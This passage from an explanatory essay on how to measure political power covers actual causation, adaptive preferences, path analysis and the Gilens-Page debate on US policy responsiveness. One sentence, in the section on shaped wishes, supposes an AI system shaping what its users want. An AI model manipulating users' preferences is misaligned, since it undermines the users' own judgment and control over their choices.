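One solution is to look at groups, since on Goldman's account any two members together had power over the bridge. But so did A, B and the townsman. To exclude him, the account must count only groups that would lose their power if any member left, which here are A and B, A and C, and B and C. A similar idea is standard in voting theory. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, explains that a *minimal winning coalition* is a winning group in which every member is critical, and that a *dummy* is somebody who never belongs to one and so can never turn a winning group into a losing one by leaving.

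Another solution is to use *ex ante* power, which averages over what the other members might have wanted, as the voting power indices do. A has some of this power, and the townsman has none. Braham defends this approach by comparing power to solubility. A grain of salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and the United States Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if the president never vetoes anything. He is surely right that people can have power they never use. But the average doesn't show who brought about this particular bridge.

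For that question, we can use tests of *actual causation*, which are about whether one particular event caused another. *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose* (Fischer, 2023) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle was. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. So the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, but we still say that she broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

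The definition Fischer uses comes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Leaving out the symbols, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of setting other variables to different values, or holding them fixed, so that the outcome depends on the event.
3. With the event in place, the outcome still happens under that setting. This must remain true if one applies only part of the setting, or holds any of the remaining variables at the values they actually had.
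4. The event contains nothing superfluous.

They also require the imagined situation to be at least as normal as the actual one, to avoid, for example, blaming a house fire on the oxygen in the air as well as on the short circuit.

A's wish in the unanimous vote meets the second condition. If B's vote is changed to no and C's stays at yes, the bridge goes ahead if A wants yes, because there are two yes votes, but not if she wants no, because there is only one. Her wish meets the third condition because her vote and C's are enough. By the same reasoning, B's and C's wishes also meet both conditions. The townsman's wish fails because no combination of votes makes the outcome depend on it.

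The third condition matters for people who have power in reserve. Suppose the farmer with the rain machine wants rain on a day when it is coming anyway, and she leaves the machine off. If the day had been dry, whether it rained would have depended on what she wanted, because she would have switched the machine on to get rain. But the third condition also requires that it would rain on that dry day with the machine off, as it actually was, and it would not. So her wish did not cause the rain. Billy's throw fails the same condition because his stone never actually hit the bottle. Dowding's elites who "keep their power in reserve" are in the farmer's position when they get what they want without any influence but could have fought for it successfully.

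Whether to use the simple test or the more complicated one depends on what one wants to know. Fischer makes this point about causation in general. Someone who wants to save the bottle has to stop both Suzy and Billy, so he has little reason to single out Suzy. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment for what they actually did may care a lot about the difference between them. Similarly, a lobbyist who wants to stop the bridge needs to know that winning over A would be useless unless he also won over B or C, while a voter deciding whom to thank for the bridge has reason to thank all three.

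### Where the wish came from

Braham mentions a slave whose preferences match his master's perfectly. The slave always gets what he wants, but he may have no power.

His success shows only that his wishes match what happens, and three different causal structures could produce that match. Let S be what the slave wants, M what the master wants and O what happens in the household:

- the slave's wish causes the outcome: O = S
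- the outcome causes the slave's wish: S = O
- the master's wish causes both: O = M and S = M

In the first case the master has given up running the household and does whatever the slave likes. In the second the slave learns to like whatever happens to him. In the third he copies the master's tastes, and the master decides what happens. A diary that recorded every wish of the slave's and every outcome would show a perfect match in all three cases. They differ in what happens when one changes a single variable from outside:

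| What produces the match | If only the slave's wish changes | If only the outcome changes |
|---|---|---|
| The slave's wish causes the outcome | The outcome changes too | His wish stays the same |
| The outcome causes his wish | The outcome stays the same | His wish changes too |
| The master's wish causes both | The outcome stays the same | His wish stays the same |

The slave has power over what happens only in the first case. When nobody can carry out such a change, timing can help tell the cases apart. If the slave regularly comes to like a new arrangement some weeks after it begins, his liking can't have caused it. Timing isn't conclusive, though, because he may foresee a new arrangement and adjust his wishes in advance.

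In a fourth case, the slave chooses the crops, but the master has brought him up to want whatever the master wants, so S = M and O = S. If the slave's wish changed, the crops would change, so he does have power over them. The origin of his wishes doesn't change this, since everybody's wishes come from somewhere. The master also has power over the crops, which he exercises through the slave. A neighbour who wanted different crops could get them by persuading either man, though if he persuaded only the slave, the master might try to change the slave's mind back.

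Lukes and Haglund think the powerful often get their way by influencing what other people believe and want. The simplest method is deception through censorship. They also cite Thomas Frank's account of politics in Kansas, where Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as a way to help small farmers. Farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed, and the very rich gained most from repeal. If voters supported repeal to help small farmers, their wishes may have influenced policy, but the campaigners influenced those wishes. An AI system that shaped what its users wanted would raise the same problem.

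The fact that a wish serves somebody's interests doesn't show that he shaped it. Campaigners against the estate tax shaped voters' wishes only if the voters would have wanted something else had the campaigners wanted something else. If small farmers would have opposed the tax whatever anybody told them, the campaigners were lucky that the farmers agreed with them.

### Wanting only what is available

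People also change their own wishes to fit what they can get. In the fable, the fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call such wishes *adaptive preferences*. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, defines a person's preferences as adaptive if losing the option she liked best leads her to rank the best remaining option above it.

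Adapting one's preferences goes further than making the best of a bad choice. Braham describes a man who hands over his wallet to a gunman and lives. In one sense he got what he wanted, since he preferred losing the wallet to dying. But he would still rather have kept both, so his preferences haven't adapted. They would have adapted if he had come to prefer being without the wallet.

People sometimes adapt their desires to the options they have, which is a problem for theories that measure freedom by what people want. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, until a new government bans all universities that teach medicine. After a while he comes to prefer farming. Some measures of freedom compare two sets of options by counting how many of a person's favourites each contains. While Bob wants to be a doctor, only his old options contain his favourite, so by this measure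 he was freer before the ban. Once he prefers farming, both sets contain his favourite, so he counts as being as free under the ban as he was before it, even though all that has changed since the ban is his preference.

*Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom* (Dowding and van Hees, 2007) traces this problem to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Negative freedom* is the absence of interference by other people, and many of its defenders try to avoid the problem by leaving preferences out of the definition. Whether Bob is free to study medicine then depends on whether anybody would prevent him, not on what he wants. As Braham explains, if nobody would prevent Bob, he is free to study medicine and would succeed if he tried. If somebody would prevent him, giving up medicine doesn't increase his *counterfactual success*, because he would still fail if he tried to study it.

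Dowding and van Hees argued, however, that theories of negative freedom have to let a person's own preferences help determine how free she is. In *How Changes in One's Preferences can Affect One's Freedom* (Carter 2008), Carter and Matthew Kramer reply by distinguishing direct from indirect dependence. They reject direct dependence but regard indirect dependence as unavoidable and harmless. Suppose a woman's wish to go to university angers her husband so much that he hides the car keys, and she can no longer drive to work. Her wish has reduced her freedom, but only by causing him to interfere. This seems acceptable, unlike Bob's case, because her options have changed. Dowding and van Hees (2008), in *Counterfactual success again*, answered that they wanted a conception of freedom that could eventually be used to measure it across groups and societies. For that purpose, it is important not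 to score a population as free merely because it has given up hope.

Some theorists instead replace Bob's actual preferences with those it would be reasonable for him to hold, but Costella objects that they can't agree on what is reasonable. Basing reasonable preferences on his own deeper values requires knowing how each value ranks his options, which Bob himself may not know. Costella would instead use his actual preferences to judge how far his options let him express himself. To express himself, he needs alternatives he can turn down, which a man who farms because he can't do anything else doesn't have.

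The dependence test already gives the right answer about Bob's power. After he adapts, he is more successful at getting what he wants, but he still couldn't become a doctor if he wanted to, so his power over whether he becomes one is still zero. A researcher who asked people only whether they had got what they wanted would miss this, and would find the fewest complaints where people had adapted most completely.

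### The order of the checks

Suppose somebody has got what she wanted, and the claim that she had power over it already specifies the outcome, the time and the preferences to compare. The checks then go in this order:

1. Change her preference and leave its causes alone. If the outcome changes to what she would then want, she had power over it, and one can go straight to the third step. This is true of A when the committee votes two to one.
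2. If the outcome stays the same, check for overdetermination before calling it luck. Set other people's preferences to different values and apply the test for actual causation. A passes in the unanimous vote and shares the power with B and C. The townsman fails, and so does the farmer on a rainy day, though she has power in reserve.
3. Find out where her preference came from. If she passed either of the earlier steps, anyone who shaped her preference may have had power over the outcome through her. If she failed both, look for what made her wish match the outcome. She may have adapted to it like Bob, somebody else may have caused both, as the slave's master did, or it may have been a coincidence.

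The source of the preference comes last because it can't undo a positive result from the first two steps. The slave who chooses the crops has power over them even though his master taught him what to want. A neighbour who started with the source might dismiss the slave as a mere instrument and overlook someone worth persuading.

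## Estimating power from data with path analysis

Because the bridge committee decided by majority rule, we could calculate what it would have done if A had wanted something else. Most political decisions have no such simple rule. For example, nobody can write down the formula by which the wishes of a president, an industry and several million voters produce a tax law. To learn how much such laws depend on each one's wishes, a researcher has to estimate it from many cases in which she knows what they wanted and what happened.

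Nagel proposed estimating power with *path analysis*, a method for inferring the strength of causal links from correlations. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed it about a century ago at the US Department of Agriculture. According to Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis*, he and other early users studied topics such as guinea pig coloration, and social scientists adopted the method in the second half of the twentieth century. In Nagel's version, people's preferences are the causes, the outcome is the effect, and the strength of the link between them is the amount of power.

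The researcher starts with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to each thing it directly affects, then estimates a number for each arrow, called a *path coefficient*. It is measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a variable typically strays from its average). A coefficient of 0.5 means that if the cause rises by one standard deviation, and the effect's other direct causes stay the same, the effect rises by half a standard deviation. Causes can also act indirectly, through other variables. In a University of Exeter teaching example, age may affect job satisfaction both directly and through its effects on income and autonomy at work.

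### A mayor and her finance director

Suppose a researcher records, for each of 300 items in a town's past budgets, how much the mayor wanted to raise spending (A), how much the finance director wanted to raise it (B) and how much the town raised it (O). The researcher standardises each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mayor wanted a rise of 4 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an item for which she wanted 6 per cent has a standardised A of 1.

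The researcher finds these correlations:

- 0.5 between the mayor's wishes and the director's
- 0.5 between the mayor's wishes and spending
- 0.7 between the director's wishes and spending

She believes that the director takes his lead from the mayor and that both of them influence spending. That gives two equations:

- B = pA + other causes
- O = aA + bB + other causes

If the other causes are unrelated to A and to one another, each correlation is the sum of the routes that connect the two variables, and each route contributes the product of its coefficients. The mayor's wishes are connected to spending directly (a) and through the director (p × b). The director's wishes are connected to spending directly (b), and also because the mayor influences both (p × a). So:

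- 0.5 = p
- 0.5 = a + 0.5b
- 0.7 = b + 0.5a

Substituting a = 0.5 − 0.5b into the last line gives 0.7 = 0.75b + 0.25, so b = 0.6 and a = 0.2.

If the mayor wanted one standard deviation more, spending would rise by 0.2 standard deviations directly. The director would also want 0.5 more, which would add 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The mayor's *total effect* is therefore 0.5. The director's total effect is 0.6. His wishes have a correlation of 0.7 with spending, but 0.1 of that arises because the mayor influences both.

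The total effect is the better measure of power here, because Nagel's definition covers any way in which preferences produce their effect, including persuading the finance director. But adding the two officials' total effects doesn't give their combined power, because the mayor's total includes the 0.3 that passes through the director, and that 0.3 depends on the same link that gives him his 0.6.

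### The same data with a different diagram

Now suppose that the mayor and the director never discuss the budget, but both read the same engineers' reports. The reports affect each official's wishes with a coefficient of about 0.71, which produces the correlation of 0.5 between their wishes (0.71 × 0.71). The data and the direct effects of 0.2 and 0.6 are the same as before. But if the mayor had wanted something else, the director's wishes would not have changed, because the reports would have been the same, so the mayor's total effect is now only her direct effect of 0.2.

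The director might also be the one who persuades the mayor. In that case he has the larger indirect influence:

| Why the two officials' wishes are correlated | Mayor's total effect | Director's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor influences the director | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both read the same reports | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The director influences the mayor | 0.2 | 0.7 |

All three diagrams fit the data perfectly, so collecting more of the same data would not help the researcher choose between them. She has to know something about how the town works before she can start.

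Data can be evidence against a diagram that leaves out an arrow. If the mayor affected spending only through the director, her wishes would have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with spending, but the actual correlation is 0.5. *Illustrating Causal Models*, a book chapter by the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, argues that a causal graph's strongest claims are in the arrows it omits. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim because it means the direct effect is zero, while an arrow allows for an effect of any size, including none.

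To tell whether the mayor influences the director, the researcher needs something that changes the mayor's wishes without otherwise affecting the director or the budget. Suppose the town clerk picks items by lot and gives the mayor, and nobody else, a briefing that makes her keener on them. If the briefings have a correlation of 0.4 with her wishes, the diagrams make different predictions:

- If she influences the director, the briefings will have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 with his wishes and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 with spending.
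- If she doesn't, they will have no correlation with his wishes and one of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 with spending.

Dividing the briefing's correlation with spending by 0.4 gives her total effect, which is 0.5 or 0.2. Economists call such a briefing an *instrument*. The method works only if the briefing affects spending solely through her wishes. If she leaves the briefing on the director's desk, it might change his mind directly.

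### How the estimates go wrong

Many mistakes in path analysis come from causes that the diagram omits. Suppose public opinion affects the mayor's wishes with a coefficient of 0.7 and, because councillors read the polls, affects spending with a coefficient of 0.6. The mayor has no influence on spending, but her wishes will still correlate with it at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A researcher who left out public opinion would report this correlation as the mayor's power. If the researcher added a good measure of opinion, the mayor's coefficient would drop to zero.

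A coefficient that changes a lot as one adds plausible causes is a warning sign, but adding variables can also create an error. When the mayor influences the director, adding the director's wishes to the regression cuts the mayor's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.2, because the new coefficient leaves out the part of her power that she exercises through him.

The estimate can also be wrong because the outcome affects the preference. Suppose the mayor has no influence but comes to like whatever the town spends, as Bob came to like farming. If spending affects her wishes with a coefficient of 0.5, a regression of spending on her wishes will also give 0.5. It helps to ask her what she wants before each decision and to check whether last year's budget predicts this year's wishes, but neither check is conclusive if she can anticipate decisions.

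People's wishes are also hard to measure. Suppose half the variation in the mayor's recorded wishes is noise. In the original example, her direct effect would then appear to be 0.12 instead of 0.2, while the director's would rise from 0.6 to 0.66. He gets credit for some of her influence because his wishes are correlated with hers, so they carry information about what she wanted that her own noisy record misses. People whose preferences the researcher measures more accurately can therefore look more powerful than they are. Asking everyone the same question twice gives some idea of how much noise there is.

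The method fails when a preference never varies. If an industry opposes every tax on its products, the data can't show what would have happened if it had wanted one. The industry may have complete control over these taxes or none. The problem is easy to notice because the preference has a standard deviation of zero, but the only solutions are to find cases where the industry wanted something else or to study how the decisions are made.

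Even when preferences vary, standardised coefficients depend on how much they vary. Suppose that in two towns, every extra percentage point the mayor wants adds one point to spending. In Northtown, the mayor's wishes have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the combined effect of all other causes, which are unrelated to her wishes, has a standard deviation of about 3.5. Spending then has a standard deviation of 4, so her standardised coefficient is 1 × 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Southtown is the same except that its mayor's wishes have a standard deviation of only 1. The standard deviation of spending falls to about 3.6, and her coefficient to 1 × 1 ÷ 3.6 = 0.28. Both mayors could change spending by the same amount if they wanted to, so the unstandardised coefficient, which is 1 in both towns, is better for comparing their power. The standardised coefficient is more useful for explaining why spending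 varied as it did.

Finally, path analysis usually assumes that effects add up, which isn't true when people have vetoes. Suppose an item passes only if both the mayor and the director want it, and each is as likely to want it as not, independently of the other. The best-fitting linear model gives each of them a coefficient of 0.5 and predicts that an item has a 75 per cent chance of passing if both want it, 25 per cent if only one does and −25 per cent if neither does.

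The negative probability shows that the model has the wrong form. The mayor's wish decides the outcome when the director wants the item and has no effect when he doesn't. If he started to want 90 per cent of items, her coefficient would rise to 0.9, even though the rule would be the same. Multiplying the two officials' wishes, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives the correct outcome every time.

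### What later causal inference adds

Estimating power this way depends on whether a regression coefficient can be used to predict what would happen if somebody changed the cause. The statistician David Freedman pressed this question in *As Others See Us: A Case Study in Path Analysis* (1987), using the effect of education on income as an example. People with more schooling earn more, but a government can't work out from that alone how much incomes would rise if it kept everyone at school for another year.

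With structural causal models, we define the effect before choosing a regression to estimate it. The total effect of the mayor's wish is the difference in what the town would spend if an intervention set her wish to one value rather than another. This definition applies whatever form the equations take. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives definitions of direct and indirect effects that match the usual path coefficients in linear models but differ from them in nonlinear ones.

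The veto example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an item still needs both signatures, but the director now signs whatever the mayor wants. An item passes if she wants it and fails otherwise, so her total effect is 1. Her direct effect is the change in the outcome when her wish goes from no to yes but the director acts as he would have if she had wanted no. The item fails for lack of his signature, so the direct effect is 0. Her indirect effect is the change in the outcome when her wish stays at no but the director acts as he would have if she had wanted yes. The item now fails for lack of her signature, so the indirect effect is also 0. In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total.

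The diagram also determines which variables to hold constant. A regression that estimates the mayor's total effect should hold constant whatever affects both her wishes and spending, but nothing that her wishes affect. If she influences the director, the regression should therefore leave out his wishes. If the two merely read the same reports, it should include either the reports or his wishes.

Even when a common cause can't be measured, a researcher can work out how strong it would have to be to explain away a correlation. A hidden cause adds the product of its path coefficients on the two variables to the correlation between them. If the mayor's wishes and spending have a correlation of 0.5, the hidden cause would need a coefficient of about 0.7 on each. The researcher can then consider whether she could have missed a cause that strong.

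### Average citizens, the affluent and US policy

The best-known study of whose preferences shape national policy is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). It used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in US policy. For each change, Gilens and Page estimated support among people at the median income, whom they treated as average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they treated as a proxy for economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups. The outcome was whether the government adopted the change within four years.

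They scaled each group's support to run from 0 to 1 and estimated the coefficients both separately and together:

| Whose preferences | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The last column shows the famous result. When support among the affluent goes from its lowest level to its highest and the other two variables stay the same, the predicted probability of adoption rises by 76 percentage points. For average citizens it rises by 3 points, which is well within the margin of error. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

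The full model explains only 7.4 per cent of the variance in outcomes. The coefficients could still be right, since a cause can have a real effect on an outcome that mostly depends on other things. But causes that the model omits could account for much of the remaining variance.

The coefficient of 0.03 measures only the "independent" influence of average citizens, because the model holds the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups constant. In the same way, the researcher held the director's wishes constant when she found that the mayor's direct effect was 0.2. If average citizens influence what the affluent want or what interest groups lobby for, the coefficient leaves out that part of their power. The coefficient for the affluent likewise leaves out any influence they have through average citizens.

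### Getting what you want is a different matter

The political scientist Peter Enns objected that average citizens still often get the policies they want. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), he found a correlation of 0.94 between the preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans. Even on questions where the two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points, the correlation was 0.68.

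Two income groups can differ in how much they support policies and still rank them the same way. In one of Enns's hypothetical examples, 72 per cent of the middle-income group and 60 per cent of the affluent favour more school funding, while 52 and 40 per cent respectively favour a higher minimum wage. The gap is 12 points on both policies, but a politician who followed either group would put school funding first. Enns then estimated what policy would look like if politicians ignored the affluent and responded to the middle as strongly as Gilens thought they responded to the affluent. The result was much the same as actual policy.

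He called this *coincidental representation*. If the middle has no influence of its own, it gets what it wants only by luck. Gilens and Page had likewise described ordinary citizens who win as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015) that there was not enough coincidence to leave middle-income Americans satisfied. He found that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this finding came from only 5.1 per cent of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 policies would have turned out differently between 1981 and 2004.

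Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien took a similar approach in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals in the data. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell extended the comparison to many countries in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024) and found that the rich had slightly more influence.

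But counting wins is a poor guide to power here, as it was for the shopkeeper and her rival. Suppose the middle and the affluent disagree about 200 proposals, with each group in favour of 100, and every proposal has a one in three chance of passing regardless of what anyone wants. The affluent would win on about 33 of the proposals they favour and 67 of those they oppose, or 100 in total. The middle would also win on about 100, so a researcher who counted wins would find the two groups equal, even though neither had any influence on the outcomes.

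### Can the data separate the groups?

Other critics argued that the regression itself was unreliable. Bashir (2015) simulated data and reported that the test used by Gilens and Page tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle. Gilens disputed the simulations in *Simulating Representation: The Devil's in the Detail* (2016). When two groups' preferences have a correlation of 0.94, most of the difference between them could be measurement error. Gilens and Page corrected for such error, including error that affects both groups alike. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reports that the results change a lot with the size of this correction, that nobody can know the correct size for sure, and that Gilens and Page's correction is almost certainly too large.

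Gilens had also tried the simpler method of keeping only the proposals on which two groups clearly disagreed. On the 723 proposals where support among the poor (at the 10th income percentile) and the affluent differed by more than 10 points, he estimated a coefficient of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. These coefficients are on a different scale from those of Gilens and Page. Other researchers have used this method to conclude that policy does not respond to women's preferences.

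Enns's main argument in 2026 is that this method can go wrong because of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that exists within each of several groups disappears or reverses when one combines them. Four invented proposals show how:

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New motorway | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Lower business tax | 50% | 70% | 45% |
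| Rent control | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Free school meals | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Of the two proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do, the one with more support from the poor has a 10-point higher chance of adoption. The same is true of the two proposals that the poor like more. This difference doesn't appear when all four proposals are pooled. The chance of adoption is then 35 per cent when 30 per cent of the poor are in favour, 35 per cent when 70 per cent are, and on average 35 per cent when half are.

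At least two rules would produce these numbers:

- Politicians ignore the poor. The chance of adoption is 10 points plus half the support among the affluent.
- Politicians respond equally to both. The chance is 5 points plus a quarter of the support in each group, and business lobbies add 10 points to the motorway and the tax cut, which they happen to favour.

If support for rent control among the poor rose from 50 to 70 per cent, the policy's chance of adoption would stay at 25 per cent under the rule that ignores the poor but rise to 30 per cent under the equal-response rule. So the poor have some power only under the equal-response rule, and we can't tell from the table which rule is right.

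Enns did something similar with simulated data that resembled Gilens's. He made policy respond equally to the poor and the affluent, with a coefficient of 0.164 for each, and gave an extra chance to proposals that the affluent liked more. When he applied Gilens's method to 1,000 simulated datasets, the typical estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found in the real data. When he accounted for the extra chance in the real data, the coefficients were 0.33 and 0.31.

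But the simulation may not give both groups equal influence. If proposals have an extra chance *because* the affluent like them more, then the affluent have a kind of influence that the poor lack. Enns thinks that cause is implausible, since politicians rarely know how far the two groups differ and have little reason to care. He prefers the political scientist Robert Erikson's explanation that the political environment is more favourable to these proposals for other reasons, such as organised interests or politicians' own views.

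The real data give this some support. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor favoured a 700 million dollar cut in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. In 1989, 17 per cent of the affluent and 30 per cent of the poor favoured a larger defence budget. If politicians only followed the affluent, the two proposals should have had the same chance of being adopted. But Enns estimates that proposals like the Medicare cut have a better chance than proposals like the defence increase. This difference seems hard to explain by the wishes of the affluent, who overwhelmingly opposed both, and easier to explain by somebody else's.

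Enns also simulated policy that followed only the affluent, and applied a method that avoids Simpson's paradox. The estimates were 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. When policy followed only the poor, both estimates were 0.31. The groups' preferences are so similar that both appear to have influence even when only one does. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds to any particular income group, including the poor.

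The effects of two groups' preferences are easier to separate when those preferences are less alike. The preferences of the public as a whole are almost uncorrelated with those of business groups (−0.07). Using all 1,779 proposals, Enns estimated coefficients of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for groups with a mass membership, such as unions. The difference between the public and business could be due to chance. Like any others, these estimates can be biased by omitted causes and feedback. For example, if politicians who have already decided on a policy also persuade the public to support it, the public will seem more powerful than it is.

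The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much any of this changes the political conclusions. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), he suggested that people had always taken claims like "politicians listen to rich people" as relative. Enns replied that many had taken them literally, and that the public could do nothing if policymakers really ignored most voters.

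Gilens and Page's study can't measure the influence of the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about 155,000 dollars in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they found belonged to a much smaller group of multimillionaires and billionaires. If so, the very rich are an omitted cause, and the coefficient of 0.76 may partly measure how often people at the 90th percentile agree with them.

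### Telling legislators what their constituents want

An experiment avoids many of these problems, but researchers can't easily change what thousands of people want. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson instead changed a later step in the causal chain, what legislators knew about their constituents' opinions. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), they surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They then gave half the legislators, chosen at random, the survey results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

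Because Butler and Nickerson chose the legislators at random, hidden common causes and feedback are unlikely to explain the difference. But they changed what legislators knew, not what constituents wanted, so the experiment measures only part of the constituents' power. For example, constituents' wishes might affect a legislator's vote only through his beliefs about those wishes. If their wishes affect his beliefs with a coefficient of 0.2, and his beliefs affect his vote with a coefficient of 0.5, the constituents' total effect on his vote is 0.1. If a survey raises the first coefficient to 0.8, their total effect rises to 0.4, even though he cares no more about their wishes than before.

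The experiment therefore suggests that many legislators were willing to follow their constituents but didn't know what those constituents wanted. It covers only one set of proposals in one state, and it can't show whether legislators would respond equally to rich and poor constituents. One could test that by giving randomly chosen legislators the results for different income groups, if the groups disagreed enough that legislators had to choose between them.

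## Computing power in a game by changing a player's preferences

A researcher who knows the rules of a decision can work out what would have happened if somebody had wanted something else, without needing hundreds of past cases. She describes the decision as a *game*, which specifies the players, their possible moves, the outcome of every combination of moves, and what the players want. She then looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. To measure a player's power, she changes that player's preferences, finds the new equilibrium and compares the two outcomes. This is the same intervention as in the bridge committee, except that the other players may now react to it.

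In most of the games below, the outcome is a point on a line, such as a tax rate. Each player has an *ideal point* and prefers outcomes closer to it.

### Averaging does not remove luck

In 1999 the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis complained that voting indices ignore what players want and how they act on it. Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt responded with an index for games. They knew Barry's distinction between power and luck, and hoped that luck would cancel out over many situations. Their method draws the players' ideal points and the status quo at random, finds the equilibrium, and repeats this to get the average distance between the outcome and each player's ideal point. It then compares that distance with the average for a dummy player, who has no say but whose wishes vary over the same range:

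index = (dummy's average distance − player's average distance) ÷ dummy's average distance

Suppose a dictator sets a policy between 0 and 1, and each player's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The dictator's average distance from the outcome is 0 and the dummy's is 1/3, so the dictator correctly scores 1 and the dummy 0. But suppose the dictator also has a little brother who has no say, shares the dictator's ideal point half the time, and otherwise has independent tastes. His average distance is 1/6, so he scores (1/3 − 1/6) ÷ 1/3 = 0.5. A powerless rival whose ideal point is always 1 minus the dictator's has an average distance of 1/2 and scores −0.5.

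The index therefore measures expected success, as Napel and Widgrén pointed out. Averaging removes the luck of a single occasion, but not the lasting luck of having the right brother. In 2002 Steunenberg and Schmidtchen suggested comparing each player with his own dummy. If the little brother's dummy has the same tastes as he does, they have the same average distance and he scores 0. Napel and Widgrén grant that this solves some of the problems, but an average over many situations still can't show who had power over a particular decision.

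### Small changes in what a player wants

Napel and Widgrén start with a particular decision and ask how far the outcome would move if a player's ideal point moved slightly:

sensitivity = change in the equilibrium outcome ÷ change in the player's ideal point

A player's sensitivity is the derivative of the outcome with respect to her ideal point. Suppose three committee members with ideal points of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 decide by majority. The outcome is 0.5, the ideal point of the *median voter*, because a majority would oppose any move away from it. If the median voter wanted 0.51 instead, the outcome would be 0.51, so her sensitivity is 1. If either of the other members' ideal points moved by 0.01, the outcome would still be 0.5, so their sensitivity is 0.

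But the third member has some power. If she wanted 0.3 instead of 0.9, the ideal points would be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the committee would choose 0.3. The derivative doesn't capture this because a small change in her ideal point leaves her on the same side of the median. Napel and Widgrén also define measures for larger changes, including the largest change in the outcome that a player could cause, so this objection applies only to using the derivative alone.

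Sensitivity can also exceed 1. In one of their examples, an agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to five voters and needs four votes. The status quo is 0. He can do without the voter who wants the least change, but he needs the one with the second-lowest ideal point. Suppose she wants 0.3 and he wants 0.8. She will accept anything up to 0.6, which is as far from her ideal point as the status quo is, so he proposes 0.6. If she wanted 0.31, he would propose 0.62. Her sensitivity is 2, but this large effect on the outcome doesn't bring it closer to what she wants. Its distance from her ideal point grows from 0.30 to 0.31.

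If she wanted 0.45, she would accept up to 0.9, and the agenda setter could propose his own ideal point, so her sensitivity would be 0 and his would be 1. Napel and Widgrén calculate *ex ante* power by averaging sensitivity over these cases, assuming that each ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agenda setter has to compromise 37.5 per cent of the time, so his average sensitivity is 0.625. Each voter has a 7.5 per cent chance of being the one he must satisfy, so her average sensitivity is 0.075 × 2 = 0.15.

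### Giving one player another's preferences

Görlach and Motz consider larger changes and express the result as a fraction of what a dictator would achieve. They begin with five axioms, or requirements that a measure of power should meet:

- **Null players:** a player whose preferences never affect the outcome has a power of 0.
- **Local dictators:** a player has a power of 1 if, whatever he wanted, the outcome would be the same as if everyone wanted it. This has to hold only for the preferences that the others actually have.
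- **Compound games:** if a lottery decides which of several games people play, a player's power is the average of his power in each, weighted by their probabilities. (The players together must have the same degree of control in each game.)
- **Invariance under irrelevant extensions:** adding more hypothetical preferences to the list under consideration doesn't change anyone's power.
- **Proportionality:** if a small change in a player's preferences has the same effect as a larger one would in another game, the player has proportionally more power in the first game.

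They prove that, for games in which the players' interests conflict, only one formula satisfies all five. For each other player's preference, calculate

(v(actual game) − v(she has the other's preference)) ÷ (v(everyone has hers) − v(everyone has the other's))

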